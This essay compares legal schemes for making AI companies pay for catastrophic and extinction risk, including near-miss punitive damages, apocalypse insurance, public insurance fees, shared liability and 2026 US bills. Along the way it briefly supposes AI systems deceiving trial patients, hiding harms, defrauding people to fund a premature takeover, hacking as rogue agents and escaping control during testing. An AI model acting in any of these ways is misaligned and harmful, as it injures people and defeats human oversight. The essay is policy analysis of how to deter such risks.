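Suppose the company that ran the drug trial is worth $50 billion and has a single owner with another $100 billion. Before deploying the system, the owner thought there was a 10% chance of a near miss like this one. He could have removed all the risks by waiting six months, at a cost of $8 billion. The harm he should have expected was $118 billion, so waiting was clearly best for society. His own calculation depends on limited liability:

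| | Most he could lose in a near miss | Expected loss | Waits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $50 billion | $5 billion | No |
| He owes the company's debts | $118.2 billion | $11.8 billion | Yes |

Fear of extinction does not change the result, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing $150 billion is an average loss of only $150,000. Even if he values his life at many times his fortune, his expected loss is still far below $8 billion. The example shows that the numbered argument's conclusion, that limited liability matters only for smaller catastrophes, depends on present law, which bases damages on the harm a company has done. If damages also reflected the extinction risk a company had created, limited liability could determine whether it took that risk.

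Even without limited liability, the owner expects to pay only a tenth of the $118 billion, because there is a 90% chance that no near miss occurs and nobody sues. If CT in the formula were the compensation the company had expected beforehand, the awards would be ten times as large, which would correct for this. But Weil says that in practice courts would base CT on the harm the system actually did. The corrected awards would also come to about $1.2 trillion, far more than this owner has.

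This is an example of a general limit that Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, acknowledges. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the most a court can collect from one near miss. If there are only ten, they can cover one only ten times as large. To cover the $116 quadrillion cost of extinction, there would have to be this many:

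| Most a court could collect after one near miss | Near misses needed for every extinction |
|---|---|
| $10 billion, about the limit of current insurance according to Weil | 11.6 million |
| $50 billion, the company in the example | 2.3 million |
| $150 billion, the company and its owner | 780,000 |
| $1 trillion, the limit Weil assumed in his paper | 116,000 |

Abolishing limited liability would therefore let the policy charge this owner in full for risks three times as large. But many people worry about far larger risks. If a system had a 1% chance of causing extinction, the punitive damages would exceed $1 quadrillion, which no company, owner or insurer could pay.

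Weil and Hanson both want to make companies buy liability insurance. Weil's main reason is that some leaders don't believe in the danger. He gives the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who might not take precautions against a risk he thought imaginary but would still have had to persuade an insurer. The insurer would care about near misses only if the law attached large damages to them, and it wouldn't care about extinction itself because it would never have to pay. The LessWrong reply *Foom Liability* suggests requiring the most ambitious companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, which would not quite cover the award in the example. If lawmakers required enough insurance to cover a 1% risk of extinction, nobody would sell it, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

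### Hidden warning signs

If a company has to pay only after a near miss, it can save money by preventing or hiding near misses without making its system any less dangerous. It might train the system not to deceive patients in drug trials, but leave it prone to deceiving people elsewhere. It might pay victims to keep quiet. Or it might use its most dangerous system only inside the company, where an accident would be less likely to injure anyone who could sue. Weil told AXRP that he worries about companies that "iron out" the smaller harms without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

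His reply relies on EP. He wants punitive damages to fall mostly on injuries whose cheapest prevention would also reduce the larger risk. If a superficial fix could have prevented an injury, EP and the punitive damages would both be low, so the company would have little reason to make the fix just to avoid punitive damages.

But his formula doesn't quite do this, because it divides EP by the average and so only determines how the plaintiffs share N. If EP were 0.01 for every patient in the drug trial, the awards would still total $118 billion, and the company would have just as strong a reason to hide the problem. The reply works only if courts refuse to award punitive damages when EP is low for everyone. Weil may intend this, since he says the damages should apply to injuries correlated with the larger risk. But then the company would pay nothing for the larger risk.

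The most dangerous systems might also give no warning. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that some systems would reveal themselves because they had only a short-term goal, such as finishing the drug trial, and no reason to hide what they had done afterwards. Others might try to take over too early and fail, perhaps by defrauding people online to raise money. He also said that near misses don't have to happen. If companies expect them and take enough care to avoid the damages, there may never be a case.

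This answer depends on companies believing that a near miss is possible. A company confident that its system will either work perfectly or kill everyone would not expect to pay near-miss damages, and Weil accepts that such cases need other policies. He mentions requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do.

Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, he also points out that if a company's progress frightens its rivals into hurrying, victims of a rival's accident can't sue the company that started the rush.

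### Paying before taking the risk

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a proposal that doesn't depend on near misses. Under "apocalypse insurance", as he calls it, a company would buy permission to risk everyone's lives by paying each person in advance. At $14.2 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost the company $14.20 a person, or $116 billion worldwide. A 1% chance would cost $142,000 a person.

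Soares calls limited liability a subsidy for taking risks, but his scheme would work just as well without abolishing it. The company in the earlier example would have to raise $116 billion before deploying the system, so there would be no unpaid debt for limited liability to protect its owner from. His private wealth would matter only if he chose to contribute it.

The price is hard to set because it may not rise in proportion to the risk. People who would accept $14.20 for a one-in-a-million risk might want far more than $142,000 for a 1% risk, and some would refuse a large risk at any price because they could not spend the money if they died. Soares would also let companies borrow against their future success. A company could then promise everyone a share of the wealth its superintelligence would create. If people accepted, the company could take an enormous risk without paying anything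 beforehand, and the promise would cost its owners nothing if the system killed everyone.

Soares doesn't expect governments to adopt apocalypse insurance, and he campaigns instead for an international halt to AI development. He uses the idea mainly to argue that even people who dislike regulation should object when companies risk causing deaths they couldn't pay compensation for.

Trout's proposal is similar, but the government would collect the money. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join a public insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. The survey would include the developers because they know the most about their own systems.

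They would also have a reason to understate the danger. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If the experts predicted on average that 10% of them would put a risk at one in 1,000, and 30% did, that 30% would earn a bonus. A developer might still prefer a lower fee to the bonus, so officials could ignore its answers when setting its own fee. Trout also suggests heavy fines for experts who coordinate their answers.

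The fees would help pay for safety research. The government would add the most money to projects that several developers chose to support. Under the standard formula for this kind of funding, a project that received $25 million from each of four developers would get another $300 million, while one that received $100 million from a single developer would get nothing extra.

Trout calls this the government acting as "insurer of last resort". That makes sense for a disaster that people survive, because the government would compensate the victims and the fees would help cover its costs. But he says in a footnote that governments are "also judgment-proof" against existential risks. If everyone died, the government would pay no claims, so the part of the fee that covers extinction is really a tax. It could still change companies' behavior, because they would have to pay it before training the system.

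Weil doubts that anyone can measure the danger of an AI system well enough to tax it in advance. He prefers liability because an accident reveals something about the system that caused it, while a tax based on a model's size would charge careful and careless companies the same. Trout similarly criticizes the US government for basing its fees for insuring nuclear plants on their maximum power, which gave the operators no reason to run them more safely. But he recommends basing AI fees on computing power, so his scheme could have the same fault unless each developer's fee also reflected its precautions.

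### Making insurers and rivals pay

Trout (2024) has a separate plan for smaller catastrophes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recommends holding the developer strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance. Even with the cap, the insured developer would bear more of the risk than it does now, because Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would lead to safer systems. At $14.2 million per death, that amount covers about 14,000 deaths.

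Trout expects insurers to inspect AI companies and study the risks, as they do for nuclear plants. He cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sent a power company's board the warnings its managers had ignored. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI company can't pay for all the damage it causes, the other leading AI companies should pay the rest. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes $3 trillion of damage. It would pay its entire $1 trillion, and its rivals would divide the remaining $2 trillion. A rival responsible for 30% of the risk in the rest of the industry would owe $600 billion. Officials could estimate each company's share of the risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

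Abolishing limited liability would make the company's own shareholders liable for the missing $2 trillion. Friedman's rule would make rival companies pay instead, which has the advantage that they understand the technology and could tell when a competitor was being careless. They might agree on safety standards or share safety research to protect themselves. Companies might take less care if others had to pay for their accidents, and Friedman's main answer is that the responsible company should go bankrupt first. He also considers rescuing that company, perhaps with a loan from the others, if it is close to an important safety discovery.

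Friedman's plan deals with damages a court has already awarded, so it would do nothing after an extinction. But he says it could work alongside other liability rules, and a legislature could apply it to Weil's near-miss damages. Several companies might then share an award that would bankrupt one of them alone. They would have more reason to prevent near misses but less reason to report them, because a company that exposed a rival's secret accident might have to help pay for it.

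The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who pays | What triggers payment | Does it reach extinction risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's near-miss damages | The company and its insurer | A smaller accident linked to the larger risk | Yes, if near misses are common enough |
| Hanson's foom liability | The company and its insurer | Harm caused through an AI system, with more to pay for each warning sign | Yes, on the same condition |
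| Soares's apocalypse insurance | The company | Putting people's lives at risk, before any harm | Yes |
| Trout's public insurance | The developer, by a fee to the government | Each large training run | Yes, as a tax |
| Trout's capped liability | The developer, by insurance premiums; the insurer pays claims | Having to hold insurance; claims follow an accident | Only indirectly |
| Friedman's shared liability | The other leading companies | A judgment the responsible company can't pay | No, unless it covers near-miss damages |

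Only Soares's scheme, Trout's public insurance and one version of Tan's deposit would charge for extinction risk without waiting for an accident. In that version, a company loses its deposit if it deploys a system without a safety certificate.

These proposals would do little to restrain governments. People can sue a government only when it lets them, and Weil thinks officials respond more to politics than to damages. If a government took over the AI companies because it feared a foreign rival, it would be unlikely to let people sue it for billions of dollars in punitive damages. A company could also move to a country with weaker rules. It would still be liable for injuring people in the country it left, but courts there might find nothing to collect.

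### What American lawmakers proposed in 2026

American lawmakers and companies made several proposals in 2026 about AI disasters. None would charge for extinction risk as Weil or Soares would, and one would have reduced companies' liability:

| Proposal | What it covers | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | Protect developers from liability | Back in committee since May |
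| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents | Require reports and yearly audits | Through the legislature, then sent for the governor's signature |
| Senators' proposals | Misuse of AI and attacks by rogue AI agents | Impose civil and criminal liability | Proposed in September |
| Anthropic's draft | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Let the government block a model's release | Anthropic was lobbying for it in October |

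The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan and a transparency report. The developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. The definition of critical harm has no upper limit, so it includes extinction, but protection from lawsuits would make no difference after an extinction.

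The bill would matter most in accidents a company could afford to pay for. A hundred deaths at $14.2 million each come to $1.42 billion, which any leading AI company could pay. A developer that met the conditions could owe $900 million for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $20 billion of damage. The bill goes much further than limited liability because it also protects the company's own assets. It would prevent courts from using Weil's formula after the largest near misses, unless the developer had been reckless.

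OpenAI supported SB 3444. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another bill, SB 3261, which would require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3261 sets a similar threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Both bills needed a full Senate vote by 15 May. A week later, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

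SB 315 got further. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary written before the governor had signed the bill, says it would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would take effect in January 2027, with audits starting a year later. State officials would enforce it, but it would give victims no new right to sue. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure* says developers would have to assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents.

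A law like this could still make near-miss damages more effective. Companies would find it harder to hide warning signs if they had to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Auditors might also find a dangerous fault before it hurt anyone, when no victim could sue.

At the end of September, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. Neither kind of liability could be enforced after extinction, because there would be no courts, but the proposals could still reduce extinction risk if companies' precautions against hacking also made it harder for a system to escape their control.

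Anthropic's draft would let the government act before any harm occurred. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (2026), citing Politico, says evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess companies and their models. The government could block a release only if the model posed a risk of at least the size in the table. That threshold, fifty deaths, is low compared with extinction and applies to harm a model might cause, so the government could block a model that might kill everyone even if it had never injured anybody.

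This is a change from 2024, when Anthropic told California lawmakers that it preferred to hold companies responsible for "actual catastrophes". Weil replied that this could not deter a company from risking extinction. The new draft avoids that problem, and limited liability would not weaken it because the government would be blocking a model's release, not collecting a debt. The draft's success would depend on evaluators recognizing a dangerous model in time, and blocking the release might be too late if the model escaped during testing.
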